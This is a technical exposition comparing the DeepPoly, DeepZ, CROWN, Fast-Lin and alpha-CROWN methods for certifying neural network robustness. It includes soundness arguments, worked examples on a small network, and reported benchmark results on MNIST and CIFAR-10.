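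For an input range of [-3, 1], DeepPoly thus picks slope 0, which gives an area of 2, whereas slope 1 would give 6. For [-1, 3], it picks slope 1. The new concrete bounds are λl and u, so DeepPoly excludes negative ReLU outputs only when it picks slope 0. For [-1, 3], it allows outputs down to −1, which is lower than DeepZ's −0.75.

The soundness proof has two cases and works for every λ from 0 to 1, a freedom that later methods use to tune the slope. If x < 0, then y = 0. The lower line λx is at most 0, and the chord is at least 0 because x ≥ l. If x ≥ 0, then y = x. The lower line is at most x because λ ≤ 1, and the chord lies above x by

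u(x − l)/(u − l) − x = −l(u − x)/(u − l),

which is at least 0 because l < 0 and x ≤ u. Both cases use l ≤ x ≤ u, and the invariant guarantees this for every point in the element. The rule also preserves the invariant, since λx is never below λl and the chord is never above u.

Singh and colleagues say it is incorrect to store 0 as the lower concrete bound when λ = 1, even though a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The line y = x still allows values down to l, so the invariant would fail. Suppose a second ReLU takes y as its input and produces z. With a stored bound of 0, it looks stable, so the rule sets z = y. But the element still contains points with y = −1, for which the correct output is z = 0, and the bound z = y excludes that output.

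This loses no value of the actual network, but the transformer no longer meets the definition of soundness, which covers every point in the element. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, define γ(a) by the linear and concrete bounds together. Under that definition, the points with negative y are not in the element, so storing 0 would be sound.

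### Why DeepPoly keeps a single lower bound

The triangle relaxation has two lower edges, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. Both hold for every ReLU, and keeping both would give a tighter shape. DeepPoly keeps only one because the number of combinations grows very quickly when the analysis adds neurons together.

In the example network, keeping both edges would mean x5 ≥ 0 and x5 ≥ x3, and x6 ≥ 0 and x6 ≥ x4. The sum x7 = x5 + x6 would then have four lower bounds: 0, x3, x4 and x3 + x4. Together these bounds are as tight as possible, since x7 always equals the largest of them. But the number of bounds doubles with each unstable ReLU added to the sum, so a neuron that adds up 100 of them would have 2^100 lower bounds, about 10^30.

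When a neuron has a negative weight, its two lower bounds increase the number of upper bounds instead. A large value of x6 makes x5 − x6 small, so the lower bound of the difference uses the single upper bound of x6. The upper bound of the difference can use either of the two lower bounds of x6. In general, p neurons with positive weights and n with negative weights give up to 2^p lower and 2^n upper bounds.

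### Sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling

For a sigmoid or tanh activation g, the concrete output bounds, g(l) and g(u), are exact. The linear bounds depend on where the input interval lies, since g curves upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones.

If the interval contains both negative and positive inputs, DeepPoly uses DeepZ's two parallel lines through (l, g(l)) and (u, g(u)). If l > 0, the chord between these points lies below the curve, so DeepPoly uses it as the lower bound and keeps DeepZ's upper line. If u ≤ 0, the chord lies above the curve, so DeepPoly uses it as the upper bound and keeps DeepZ's lower line. In both of these cases, DeepPoly's region has half the area of DeepZ's parallelogram, because the chord is a diagonal of that parallelogram.

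Max-pooling, a common step in image classifiers, replaces a group of neurons with the largest value in the group. If one neuron's lower concrete bound is above the upper concrete bounds of all the others, that neuron is always the largest, so the output equals it. Otherwise, DeepPoly uses the neuron with the highest lower concrete bound as the lower linear bound. This is sound because the maximum is at least as large as every member of the group. The upper linear bound is a constant, the highest upper concrete bound in the group.

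The constant upper bound keeps no correlation with the inputs. Suppose a lies in [0, 2] and b in [1, 5], and a later layer computes max(a, b) − b. The lower linear bound of the maximum is b, so the difference is at least 0, which is exact. The upper bound of the maximum is 5, so the difference is at most 5 − b. Since b is at least 1, this gives an upper bound of 4, although the true largest difference is 1.

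### Back-substitution

For an affine neuron, both linear bounds are the weighted sum itself, so this rule loses nothing. The work lies in computing the concrete bounds. One could insert the concrete bounds of the previous layer into the weighted sum, as interval analysis does, but this would ignore every correlation between those neurons. DeepPoly uses *back-substitution* instead. To find the lower concrete bound of an expression, the analysis takes these steps:

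1. Start with the expression itself, a constant plus a weighted sum of neurons.
2. Replace each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its lower linear bound, and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its upper linear bound.
3. Collect the terms, so that each earlier neuron has one combined coefficient.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only a number remains.

For the upper concrete bound, the analysis swaps the words "lower" and "upper" in step 2. In symbols, one round of the lower bound turns v + w1·x1 + ... + wk·xk into

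v + the sum over j of ( max(0, wj)·Lj + min(0, wj)·Uj ).

The sign rule makes each round sound, because replacing a neuron with its lower bound when its coefficient is positive, or its upper bound when its coefficient is negative, never raises the value of the expression. The final number is therefore a valid lower bound. The process ends because the highest index in the expression falls in every round.

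Collecting terms before computing the bound allows them to cancel. When the upper bound of x7 reaches 0.5x3 + 0.5x4 + 2, replacing x3 and x4 gives 0.5(x1 + x2) + 0.5(x1 − x2) + 2. The x2 terms cancel, leaving x1 + 2, which is at most 3. Bounding the two brackets separately would give 4, because x2 would contribute 0.5 to each.

The order of substitution can matter too, as *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* points out. If every layer takes input only from the layer before it, all neurons in the expression belong to the same layer, so there is no order to choose. With connections that skip layers, the expression can contain neurons from different layers. For example, suppose a = ReLU(x) with x in [-1, 1], b = a + 1, and we want a lower bound on b − a, which is always 1. Replacing the later neuron b first gives a + 1 − a = 1. Replacing both neurons in the same round gives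 (a + 1) − (0.5x + 0.5), since the upper bound of a is 0.5x + 0.5. Because a is at least 0 and x is at most 1, the resulting lower bound is only 0.

Tracing every expression back to the inputs takes time, so DeepPoly can do the full substitution for only some of the neurons, or stop at a chosen layer and insert its concrete bounds. Stopping early loses every correlation that comes from the layers further back. For the upper bound of x7 in the example network, stopping at x5 and x6 gives 2 + 2 = 4. Going one step further, to x3 and x4, also gives 0.5·2 + 0.5·2 + 2 = 4. Only substituting back to the inputs lowers the bound to 3, because x3 and x4 are correlated only through x1 and x2.

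With DeepPoly's own rules, substituting further back through a layered network never loosens a bound. Each neuron's concrete bounds are the most extreme values that the linear bounds allow for that neuron alone. Inserting these concrete bounds lets each neuron take its worst value separately, whereas full substitution requires a single input to account for all the neurons at once.

### Back-substitution as a linear program

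A linear program minimises or maximises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. Any certifier that encloses ReLUs with straight lines can use this form, with one variable per neuron and the margin as the expression to minimise. If the constraints include all three edges of the triangle relaxation for each unstable ReLU, a general solver finds the best lower bound on the margin that these triangles permit. But a solver takes far longer than a few rounds of substitution, and the analysis would have to run it twice for every neuron whose l and u it needs.

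*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) interprets methods such as DeepPoly as dropping some of these inequalities until the program becomes easy to solve. When each neuron has exactly one lower and one upper linear bound, back-substitution finds the exact optimum of the remaining program. The latest neuron in the expression is then constrained only by its own two bounds. Minimizing the expression therefore sets that neuron to its lower bound if its coefficient is positive and to its upper bound if the coefficient is negative, which is the choice the sign rule makes. The paper relates back-substitution to Fourier-Motzkin elimination, a classical procedure that removes variables from a system of inequalities one at a time.

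*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes the same computation as solving the relaxed problem greedily, one layer at a time. This solves the full triangle program only approximately. The loss of precision comes entirely from the earlier choice of which lower edge to keep. DeepPoly makes that choice by area, before it is known which edge would give the tighter bound on the margin.

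### The example network

The full analysis of the DeepPoly paper's worked example starts with x1 and x2 in [-1, 1] and gives the following bounds.

| Neuron | Lower linear bound | Upper linear bound | Concrete bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| x3 | x1 + x2 | x1 + x2 | [-2, 2] |
| x4 | x1 − x2 | x1 − x2 | [-2, 2] |
| x5 | 0 | 0.5x3 + 1 | [0, 2] |
| x6 | 0 | 0.5x4 + 1 | [0, 2] |
| x7 | x5 + x6 | x5 + x6 | [0, 3] |
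| x8 | x5 − x6 | x5 − x6 | [-2, 2] |
| x9 | x7 | x7 | [0, 3] |
| x10 | 0 | 0.5x8 + 1 | [0, 2] |
| x11 | x9 + x10 + 1 | x9 + x10 + 1 | [1, 5.5] |
| x12 | x10 | x10 | [0, 2] |

The ReLUs on x3 and x4 are unstable, with l = −2 and u = 2. Both lower slopes give an area of 4, and DeepPoly uses slope 0 when the areas are equal. This gives x7 a lower bound of 0 + 0 = 0, and back-substitution gives it an upper bound of 3.

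Because x7 cannot be negative, the ReLU on x7 is stable and x9 equals x7 exactly. DeepZ treated this ReLU as unstable and added another error term. The ReLU on x8 is unstable, again with bounds −2 and 2, so the lower bound of x10 also has slope 0.

For the upper bound of x11, the analysis passes through every layer:

- x9 + x10 + 1 becomes x7 + 0.5x8 + 2
- replacing x7 and x8 gives 1.5x5 + 0.5x6 + 2
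- replacing x5 and x6 gives 0.75x3 + 0.25x4 + 4
- replacing x3 and x4 gives x1 + 0.5x2 + 4, which is at most 5.5

The lower bound of x11 is 1, because x9 and x10 are both at least 0. Output x12 lies in [0, 2].

Comparing these concrete bounds does not prove the property. The smallest x11 minus the largest x12 is 1 − 2 = −1, and the largest x11 minus the smallest x12 is 5.5, so the bounds only show that the margin is in [−1, 5.5]. Plain intervals give the same lower bound.

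DeepPoly therefore treats the margin as one more neuron, x13 = x11 − x12, and applies its affine rule to it. Substituting for x11 and x12 gives x9 + x10 + 1 − x10. The x10 terms cancel, leaving x9 + 1. Further substitution for the lower bound gives x7 + 1 and then x5 + x6 + 1. The lower bounds of x5 and x6 are 0, so the margin is at least 1. Substituting upper bounds instead gives x1 + 3, which is at most 4. The margin lies in [1, 4], which proves the property.

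The lower end of 1 is exact, whereas DeepZ reached 0.25. If both inputs range over [-r, r], the lower bounds of x5 and x6 stay at 0 and the margin stays at least 1, so DeepPoly proves the property for every r. Intervals prove it only for r < 1/2, and DeepZ only for r < 4/3. The upper end of 4 is still above the true maximum of 3, because the two chords allow x5 and x6 to be 1.5 at the same input. The full triangle program would also return [1, 4], so dropping the second lower edge loses no precision in this network.

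For a classifier with r classes, the analysis adds r − 1 such margin neurons after the last layer, one for each incorrect class.

### CROWN

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) had presented essentially the same bounds two months earlier as CROWN, in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. CROWN also encloses each activation function between one lower and one upper line and substitutes backwards according to sign. Neither paper discusses the other's method, which is consistent with the two groups having developed it independently. DeepPoly grew out of program analysis and the zonotope work, while CROWN extended Fast-Lin, an earlier method by an overlapping group of researchers.

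Fast-Lin requires the lower and upper lines to have the same slope, u/(u − l) for an unstable ReLU, so the region between them is DeepZ's parallelogram. CROWN and DeepPoly both removed this restriction. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on the largest radius they could certify around an image, averaged over 100 images. On a four-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, the radius per pixel rose from 0.00823 with Fast-Lin to 0.00997 with CROWN, a gain of 21%. On a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the gain was 26%.

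CROWN finds such a radius by running the analysis repeatedly. It fixes a radius, computes all bounds and checks the margin, then tries a larger radius if the proof succeeded and a smaller one if it failed. A single formula cannot give the radius, because the lines that enclose each activation depend on l and u, which change with the radius.

CROWN writes back-substitution as matrix operations. The coefficients of the current expression form a row vector, and each round multiplies this vector by a layer's weight matrix and then scales each entry by the slope of the line that its sign selects. The procedure ends with a linear expression in the inputs, c + w·x. If the region contains all inputs within distance ε of an image x0, the smallest value of the expression is

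c + w·x0 − ε‖w‖.

‖w‖ depends on how one measures distance. If every pixel may change by up to ε, ‖w‖ is the sum of the absolute values of w's coefficients. If ε limits the Euclidean distance, ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w. For example, the upper bound of x11, x1 + 0.5x2 + 4, is at most 5.5 on the square and at most 4 + √1.25, about 5.12, on the disc of radius 1 inside the square. DeepPoly's description covers only regions that give each pixel its own interval.

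In its basic form, CROWN subtracts an upper bound for the other class from a lower bound for the correct class. According to a footnote, merging the last layer's weights so that the network outputs the difference directly can improve the result. This has the same effect as DeepPoly's extra margin neuron, and the example network shows that a proof can depend on it.

CROWN also picks the lower slope of an unstable ReLU by area, but when u = −l the two areas are equal, and CROWN takes slope 1 where DeepPoly takes 0. Such a tie is rare with trained weights, but in the example network x3, x4 and x8 all have bounds −2 and 2. Slope 1 gives x5 ≥ x3 and x6 ≥ x4, so the lower bound of x7 becomes x3 + x4 = 2x1, which can be −2. The analysis now treats the ReLU on x7 as unstable too, with bounds −2 and 3, and gives it slope 1 because 3 is greater than 2. The margin is then at least 2x1 + 1, so the final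 lower bound is −1.

So CROWN's rule fails on this network and DeepPoly's succeeds, although their choices are equally good by the criterion both rules use. Always taking slope 0, as *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* does in its version of DeepPoly, would also succeed here. That doesn't justify using slope 0 in general, because it gives the larger region whenever u exceeds −l.

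The two methods differ more for the sigmoid and tanh. When an interval contains both negative and positive inputs, CROWN's upper line passes through the left endpoint, (l, g(l)), and is tangent to the curve at a positive input found by binary search. The lower line passes through the right endpoint and is tangent to the curve at a negative input. For the sigmoid on [-2, 2], both lines have a slope of about 0.204 and lie about 0.055 apart, whereas DeepPoly's lines are 0.342 apart, so CROWN's region has about a sixth of the area. But CROWN's upper line reaches 0.935 at x = 2, where the sigmoid is 0.881. Such a line would violate the invariant if used with DeepPoly's concrete bounds of g(l) and g(u).

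### Proving robustness to rotation

DeepPoly's input regions are boxes, which poorly approximate some natural changes to an image, such as rotation. The pixels change together as the angle changes, so the rotated versions of an image form a curve in the space of images. A box around this curve lets each pixel vary independently, so it contains many images that are not rotations of the original.

Singh and colleagues used DeepPoly to prove a network robust to rotations of an MNIST image of the digit 3. They describe this as the first such proof for rotations that interpolate between pixels. It covers every image produced by first changing each pixel by up to 0.001 and then rotating the picture by any angle between −45 and 65 degrees.

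A rotation program computes each pixel of the new image by finding the position in the old image that moves there and averaging the pixels around it, with more weight on closer ones. Singh and colleagues ran interval analysis on this program with an interval of angles as input, which gives a lower and an upper bound for each pixel of the rotated image. They tightened these bounds using the fact that an average lies between the smallest and largest of the averaged pixels. The resulting box contains every rotated image for that range of angles, and DeepPoly can take it as an input region.

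One box for the whole range of 110 degrees was far too loose, so the range was split into 220 batches of half a degree. To get a box for each batch, its angles were split again into 300 parts, interval analysis was run on each part, and the smallest box containing all 300 results was taken. DeepPoly then ran once on each batch's box. If the network gives the right answer on all 220 boxes, it gives the right answer for every angle in the range, because the boxes together cover all the rotated images.

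They tried four combinations:

| Batches | Parts per batch | Proved? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 10,000 | no |
| 220 | 1 | no |
| 220 | 300 | yes |

With one batch and 10,000 parts, verification fails because even the best box around so wide a range of angles contains too many images that are not rotations of the original, although the computed box fits the set of rotated images closely. With 220 batches and one part each, verification fails because interval analysis of the rotation program still returns some wide pixel ranges, although the true set of images in each batch is small. The successful run took about eight minutes in total, for 66,000 interval analyses of the rotation program and 220 runs of DeepPoly.

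This experiment covers a single image and a small network with 610 hidden neurons, so it demonstrates a technique but does not establish a classifier's general robustness. Splitting works here because the rotation depends on one number, the angle. If each of 784 pixels varied independently, halving every pixel's range would produce 2^784 boxes. The domain's definition would also allow treating the angle as an extra input and bounding each pixel by linear functions of it. The experiment instead bounds each pixel by constants, so DeepPoly tracks correlations from the first layer of the network onward but not through the rotation itself.

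## Which domain gives tighter bounds

The analyses of the example network place the margin x11 − x12 in these ranges:

| Analysis | Bounds on the margin | Proves the property? |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [-1, 7] | no |
| Zonotope (DeepZ) | [0.25, 4] | yes |
| DeepPoly | [1, 4] | yes |
| Exact range | [1, 3] | |

DeepPoly has the best lower bound here, but not for every network or even for every input region of this one. For ReLU networks, DeepZ and DeepPoly differ in only one choice, the lower slope for an unstable ReLU, even though DeepZ carries noise symbols forward and DeepPoly substitutes linear bounds backward.

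### DeepZ as a form of back-substitution

DeepZ encloses an unstable ReLU y = ReLU(x) between two parallel lines of slope λ = u/(u − l). The lower line is λx. The upper line is λx − ul/(u − l), which equals λ(x − l) and is therefore the chord that DeepPoly uses. So we can write DeepZ's rule as a pair of linear bounds:

λx ≤ y ≤ λ(x − l), with λ = u/(u − l)

Back-substitution with these two bounds gives exactly DeepZ's result. Suppose we want a lower bound on an expression in which y has coefficient w after we replace all later neurons. The vertical distance between the two lines is 2μ, where μ = −ul/(2(u − l)) as in DeepZ's formula.

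- Back-substitution replaces y with λx if w is positive and with λx + 2μ if w is negative. In both cases x gets the coefficient wλ. The constant changes by 0 if w is positive and by 2wμ if w is negative.
- DeepZ replaces y with λx + μ + μ·e_new. Again x gets the coefficient wλ. The remaining part, wμ + wμ·e_new, has the minimum wμ − |w|μ, which is 0 if w is positive and 2wμ if w is negative.

The coefficients and constants therefore agree at every layer down to the inputs, and so does the final bound. This assumes both analyses use the same l and u for each ReLU, which they do if each computes its own bounds from scratch. The first affine layer is exact in both, so its ReLUs get the same lines and the next layer has the same bounds. The same reasoning applies to each later layer.

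This holds in the example network. With parallel lines, x5 ≥ 0.5x3 and x6 ≥ 0.5x4, so x7 ≥ 0.5(x3 + x4) = x1, which is at least −1. The upper bound of x7 is still 3, so the ReLU on x7 has slope 0.75. The margin is then at least 0.75x7 + 1 ≥ 0.75x1 + 1 ≥ 0.25, which is also the zonotope's lower bound.

The proof works only if the lines are parallel. If their slopes differ, the coefficient of x depends on the sign of w, which can change between queries, so one affine form per neuron would no longer work for all later queries. This is why DeepZ can run in a single forward pass, while DeepPoly has to start a new substitution for every neuron it bounds.

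Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced Fast-Lin, which uses exactly this pair of lines, in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*. Fast-Lin and DeepZ therefore prove the same properties of feedforward ReLU networks, apart from rounding. Singh and colleagues mention this equivalence in the DeepPoly paper, and their measurements are consistent with it. On an MNIST network with 610 hidden neurons, Fast-Lin and DeepZ proved the same share of properties at all six radii, although DeepZ was up to 2.5 times faster. Salman and colleagues group a third verifier, Neurify, with these two.

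Because of this equivalence, measurements of Fast-Lin's precision also apply to DeepZ. Weng and colleagues could compute exact radii only for small networks, where the radii certified by Fast-Lin and a companion method were two to three times smaller than the exact values. On larger networks, the two methods' radii were usually within about 10% of those from linear programming methods, and always within 35%.

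### Input regions with shared symbols

Zonotopes also have an advantage over DeepPoly, as its paper describes it, in that their input region need not be a box. Under the stronger lamp from the earlier example, two pixels might be x1 = 0.5 + 0.1e and x2 = 0.3 + 0.1e. The affine forms give their exact difference, 0.2, because the shared term cancels. A box lets the pixels vary independently, so it gives the wider range [0, 0.4].

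Back-substitution can recover the correlation if we treat e as the network's only input and add an affine layer that computes x1 and x2 from it. The substitution then continues through the new layer, and e cancels. The same construction works for any zonotope, because a zonotope is the image of a box of noise symbols under an affine map.

Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, use this idea on a network that reconstructs images from radio signals. If the receiver misjudges the signal's phase, all the received symbols rotate by the same unknown angle. Le and colleagues describe the rotation by two numbers and add a linear layer that computes all the symbols from them, because a separate interval for each symbol would ignore that they rotate together. On their largest model, the median certified bound on the reconstruction error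 fell from 0.46 to 0.27.

### Why neither domain dominates for ReLU

Apart from the input region, DeepZ and DeepPoly differ only in the slope of the lower line they use for an unstable ReLU. DeepZ's slope, u/(u − l), is strictly between 0 and 1, while DeepPoly picks 0 or 1. All these lines pass through the origin. With slope 0, DeepPoly's line is above DeepZ's for negative x and below it for positive x. With slope 1, the reverse is true. So neither method's region around an unstable ReLU contains the other's.

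DeepPoly's ReLU relaxation never has a larger area than DeepZ's, and the two areas are equal only when the input range [l, u] satisfies u = −l. For an input range of [-3, 1], DeepZ's parallelogram has area 3, DeepPoly's triangle has area 2, and the triangle relaxation has area 1.5. However, a smaller area does not guarantee a tighter bound on a margin.

DeepPoly is tighter for the sum x5 + x6 in the example network. It proves that the sum is never negative, while DeepZ allows values down to −1.

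The expression 0.5x − ReLU(x) with x in [-1, 1] is an example of the opposite case. It equals 0.5x for negative x and −0.5x for positive x, so its exact range is [-0.5, 0]. DeepZ writes x = e1 and ReLU(x) = 0.25 + 0.5e1 + 0.25e2. When these are substituted into the expression, the e1 terms cancel, leaving −0.25 − 0.25e2, which also has the range [-0.5, 0].

DeepPoly also finds the lower end, −0.5, because it uses the same chord. For the upper end, it replaces ReLU(x) with its lower linear bound. Slope 0 leaves 0.5x, and slope 1 leaves 0.5x − x = −0.5x. Both have a maximum of 0.5, so DeepPoly returns [-0.5, 0.5] with either slope. A lower slope of 0.5 would cancel x and give the exact range.

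Such expressions can occur in ordinary layered networks. One hidden neuron can compute ReLU(x + 1), which is stable on this range and equals x + 1, while another computes the unstable ReLU(x). The next layer can then compute 0.5 · ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) − 0.5. If the margin is 0.1 minus this result, DeepZ proves the property with a lower bound of 0.1, but DeepPoly's lower bound of −0.4 is too loose to prove it.

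The order can also change with a small change to the input region. If x1 and x2 in the example network each lie in [−0.95, 1] instead of [−1, 1], the sum x3 lies in [−1.9, 2]. Since its upper bound is slightly larger in absolute value than its lower bound, DeepPoly switches the lower slope of x5 from 0 to 1. The difference x4 lies in [−1.95, 1.95], so x6 keeps slope 0. The lower bound of x7 is then x3 + 0, which can be as low as −1.9, and its upper bound is 2.975. DeepPoly therefore treats the ReLU on x7 as unstable and gives it slope 1 as well. The lower bound on the margin is x3 + 1, which can be as low as −0.9.

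DeepZ's slopes barely move. The slope for x5 rises from 0.5 to 0.513 and the one for x9 from 0.75 to 0.753.

| Range of x1 and x2 | DeepZ's lower bound on the margin | DeepPoly's lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| [-1, 1] | 0.25 | 1 |
| [-0.95, 1] | about 0.27 | −0.9 |

DeepPoly proves the property on the full square but not on a smaller square inside it. The first proof covers the smaller square too, but a verifier run only on the smaller square returns "unknown". DeepZ's slope changes continuously with l and u, whereas DeepPoly's slope jumps from 0 to 1 when u passes −l. This jump can tighten or loosen the final bounds, depending on the later layers.

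### Why DeepPoly is tighter for sigmoid and tanh

For sigmoid and tanh, DeepPoly is never looser than DeepZ in exact arithmetic. Both bound the function with the same two parallel lines unless a neuron's input interval lies on one side of 0. In that case, DeepPoly replaces one line with the chord, so its region is half of DeepZ's parallelogram.

If DeepPoly's bounds are at least as tight as the zonotope's in one layer, they are at least as tight in every later layer. This is because when l and u get closer together, the smallest slope of the curve between them stays the same or increases, and the new parallelogram lies inside the old one.

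The difference can be large because DeepZ has to give both lines the function's smallest slope on the interval. The slope of tanh is 0.42 at 1, 0.07 at 2 and 0.01 at 3. For inputs in [0.5, 3], both of DeepZ's lines therefore have slope 0.01, although tanh rises from 0.46 to 0.995. DeepPoly's lower line is the chord, with slope 0.21. At x = 2, where tanh is 0.96, DeepZ's lower line is at 0.48 and DeepPoly's is at 0.78.

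With a slope this close to 0, the affine form is almost a constant plus a fresh noise symbol. It keeps hardly any correlation with earlier neurons, so DeepZ behaves much like interval analysis at that neuron. The looser bounds widen the intervals in the next layer, and the ends of those intervals then reach flatter parts of the curve. DeepZ can therefore lose precision abruptly as the radius grows.

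DeepPoly has the same problem, because it uses the same nearly flat lines for wide intervals that contain 0. If every interval in the network contained both positive and negative values, the argument about parallel lines would apply to every neuron, and the two analyses would return identical bounds. Any difference between them must therefore start at a neuron whose interval lies on one side of 0.

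### The experiments of 2018 and 2019

In the DeepPoly paper, Singh and colleagues compared the two methods on the first 100 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They counted only the images that the network classified correctly, and allowed every pixel to change by up to the radius ε. All runs used CPUs, with 10 cores for fully connected networks and 14 for convolutional ones.

DeepPoly proved robustness for clearly more images than Zonotope on fully connected ReLU networks. Each percentage in the table is the share of counted images that the method proved robust. The last two rows cover networks with sigmoid and tanh activations.

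| Network | Hidden neurons | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST FFNNMed | 1,810 | 0.01 | 46% | 69% |
| MNIST FFNNBig | 4,106 | 0.01 | 58% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 FFNNSmall | 610 | 0.001 | 42% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10 FFNNMed | 1,810 | 0.001 | 33% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10 FFNNBig | 7,178 | 0.001 | 64% | 84% |
| MNIST FFNNSigmoid | 3,010 | 0.03 | 23% | 80% |
| MNIST FFNNTanh | 3,010 | 0.015 | 1% | 94% |

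DeepPoly was also faster on these networks, up to 4 times faster on MNIST FFNNMed and up to 7 times faster on CIFAR-10 FFNNSmall. On the sigmoid and tanh networks, DeepPoly took at most 15 seconds on average, compared with at most 35 for DeepZ.

Singh and colleagues also counted unstable ReLUs in two of the MNIST networks, and DeepPoly left fewer than DeepZ in both. This helps explain the gap, because each ReLU that an analysis can prove stable is handled exactly and adds no error to later layers.

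The gap on the tanh network fits the reasoning about nearly flat lines, but its size depends on the particular network. In the DeepZ paper, Singh and colleagues had tested a tanh network of the same size that was trained against attacks of radius 0.3. DeepZ proved 74% of the properties on that network, at twice the radius used on this one, where it proved almost nothing. It therefore does not fail on tanh networks in general.

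The results differ for the convolutional networks. The largest ones were trained with DiffAI, which uses abstract interpretation to make networks easier to certify. The runtimes are averages.

| Network | Hidden neurons | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly | DeepZ's time | DeepPoly's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 s | 50 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 s | 61 s |
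| MNIST ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 s | 88 s |
| MNIST ConvSuper | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 s | 400 s |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 52% | 39 s | 322 s |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 62,464 | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 s | 331 s |

DeepPoly took three to ten times as long as DeepZ on these networks, because zonotopes make better use of the sparse weights in convolutional layers. At small radii, DeepPoly proved little or nothing more than DeepZ, but its lead grew with the radius. Larger radii also favored DeepPoly on a smaller DiffAI-trained MNIST network with 3,604 hidden neurons. DeepZ proved slightly more for radii up to 0.10, but at 0.12 DeepPoly proved 70% and DeepZ 53%.

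In Singh and colleagues' experiments, DeepZ proved 79% of the properties on MNIST ConvBig at ε = 0.2 and DeepPoly proved 78%, which contradicts their claim that DeepPoly is "always more precise" than its competitors on these benchmarks. The difference is only about one image, so it is weak evidence about which method is better on average. But both methods ran on the same images, so DeepZ must have proved at least one property that DeepPoly could not. The two counterexamples above show how this can happen.

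The paper doesn't explain why DeepZ did relatively well on networks trained with DiffAI. DiffAI can train with zonotopes, which may have favoured weights for which zonotope analysis is tight. Testing this would require training the same architecture once with each domain and running both verifiers on each network.

The DeepZ paper reports further results without a comparison to DeepPoly, which did not exist yet. DeepZ proved 95% of the properties at ε = 0.1 on a DiffAI-trained MNIST network with skip connections and 71,650 hidden neurons, taking 29 seconds on average. On two convolutional MNIST networks, it proved 82% with sigmoid activations and 33% with tanh at the same radius.

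### Optimising the lower slopes

Since every lower slope from 0 to 1 is sound, a verifier need not settle for either method's formula. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, treat the slopes as adjustable parameters and choose them by gradient descent. The method later became known as α-CROWN, after the symbol α that its inventors use for the lower slope. It works as follows:

1. Start with slopes from a quick rule, such as the area rule.
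2. Compute the lower bound on the margin by back-substitution.
3. Calculate how the bound would change if each slope changed slightly, and move every slope in the direction that raises the bound.
4. Reset any slope that has left [0, 1] to the nearer end, and repeat.

Each round gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop at any time and keep the tightest one. Gradient descent may miss the best slopes, but this can only make the bound looser.

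In the example network on the full square, let s be the lower slope of x5 and x6, and t the lower slope of x9. Back-substitution gives a lower bound of 1 − 2st on the margin. DeepZ's slopes of 0.5 and 0.75 give 0.25, and CROWN's slopes of 1 and 1 give −1. DeepPoly sets s = 0 and gets 1. Gradient descent starting from CROWN's slopes lowers both s and t until one of them reaches 0, DeepPoly's slope, so it also ends at 1, which is exact. For 0.5x − ReLU(x), the upper bound with slope s is |0.5 − s|, and gradient descent moves towards s = 0.5, which is DeepZ's slope.

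Salman and colleagues showed that if l and u stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as a linear program with the full triangle relaxation. The linear program can use both lower edges of the triangle, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. Adding these with weights 1 − s and s gives y ≥ sx, so choosing a slope means choosing how much weight each edge gets.

Optimised slopes can give tighter bounds than that linear program, because l and u usually come from back-substitution too. Better slopes in early layers tighten l and u, which shrinks the triangles in later layers. A linear program must use fixed values of l and u, because treating them as variables would make the problem nonlinear.

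We can see this effect in the example network by computing an upper bound on x9 − x7, which is always 0. With slope s for x5 and x6, x7 has the concrete bounds −2s and 3, and back-substitution gives an upper bound of 2s on the difference, which is 1 for DeepZ's slope of 0.5. A linear program with the same concrete bounds as DeepZ, −1 and 3, accounts for x7 ≥ 0 but still uses the chord from −1 to 3. The chord has height 0.75 at x7 = 0, so the program returns 0.75. Back-substitution gives a tighter bound when s < 0.375 and the exact value at s = 0, where the ReLU on x7 becomes stable.

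Xu and colleagues show the same pattern in a plotted example. The linear program is at first much tighter than back-substitution with slopes set by a quick rule, but optimizing the slopes by gradient descent soon makes back-substitution tighter. A new linear program that uses the improved l and u is slightly tighter still.

They measured the benefit inside a complete verifier, which splits unstable ReLUs into their two modes and bounds each case separately. The tests used three CIFAR-10 networks with 3,172 to 6,244 ReLUs, one GPU and a limit of one hour per property. The baseline was BaBSR, an earlier verifier that bounds each case with a linear program.

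| Bounding method | Speed compared with BaBSR |
|---|---|
| Back-substitution without optimised slopes, many cases at once | 0.89 to 0.96 times |
| Optimised slopes, one case at a time | 2.1 to 9.9 times |
| Optimised slopes, many cases at once | 4.5 to 44 times |

Without optimised slopes, the verifier was slightly slower than BaBSR, even though it handled hundreds of cases in parallel on the GPU, because its loose bounds made it split too often. On the deepest network, BaBSR timed out on 54% of the properties, while the full method timed out on only 1.6%. Running times measure tightness only indirectly, but the result without optimised slopes makes it unlikely that the hardware alone accounts for the gain.

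Le and colleagues (2026) describe DeepPoly as the special case of α-CROWN with no optimisation steps and slopes of 0 or 1. DeepZ's ReLU rule also fits this description, but with slopes of u/(u − l). Le and colleagues also extend the method to PReLU, an activation function that multiplies negative inputs by a learned slope a instead of replacing them with 0. For a between 0 and 1, the lower line can have any slope from a to 1, and a = 0 gives the ordinary ReLU.

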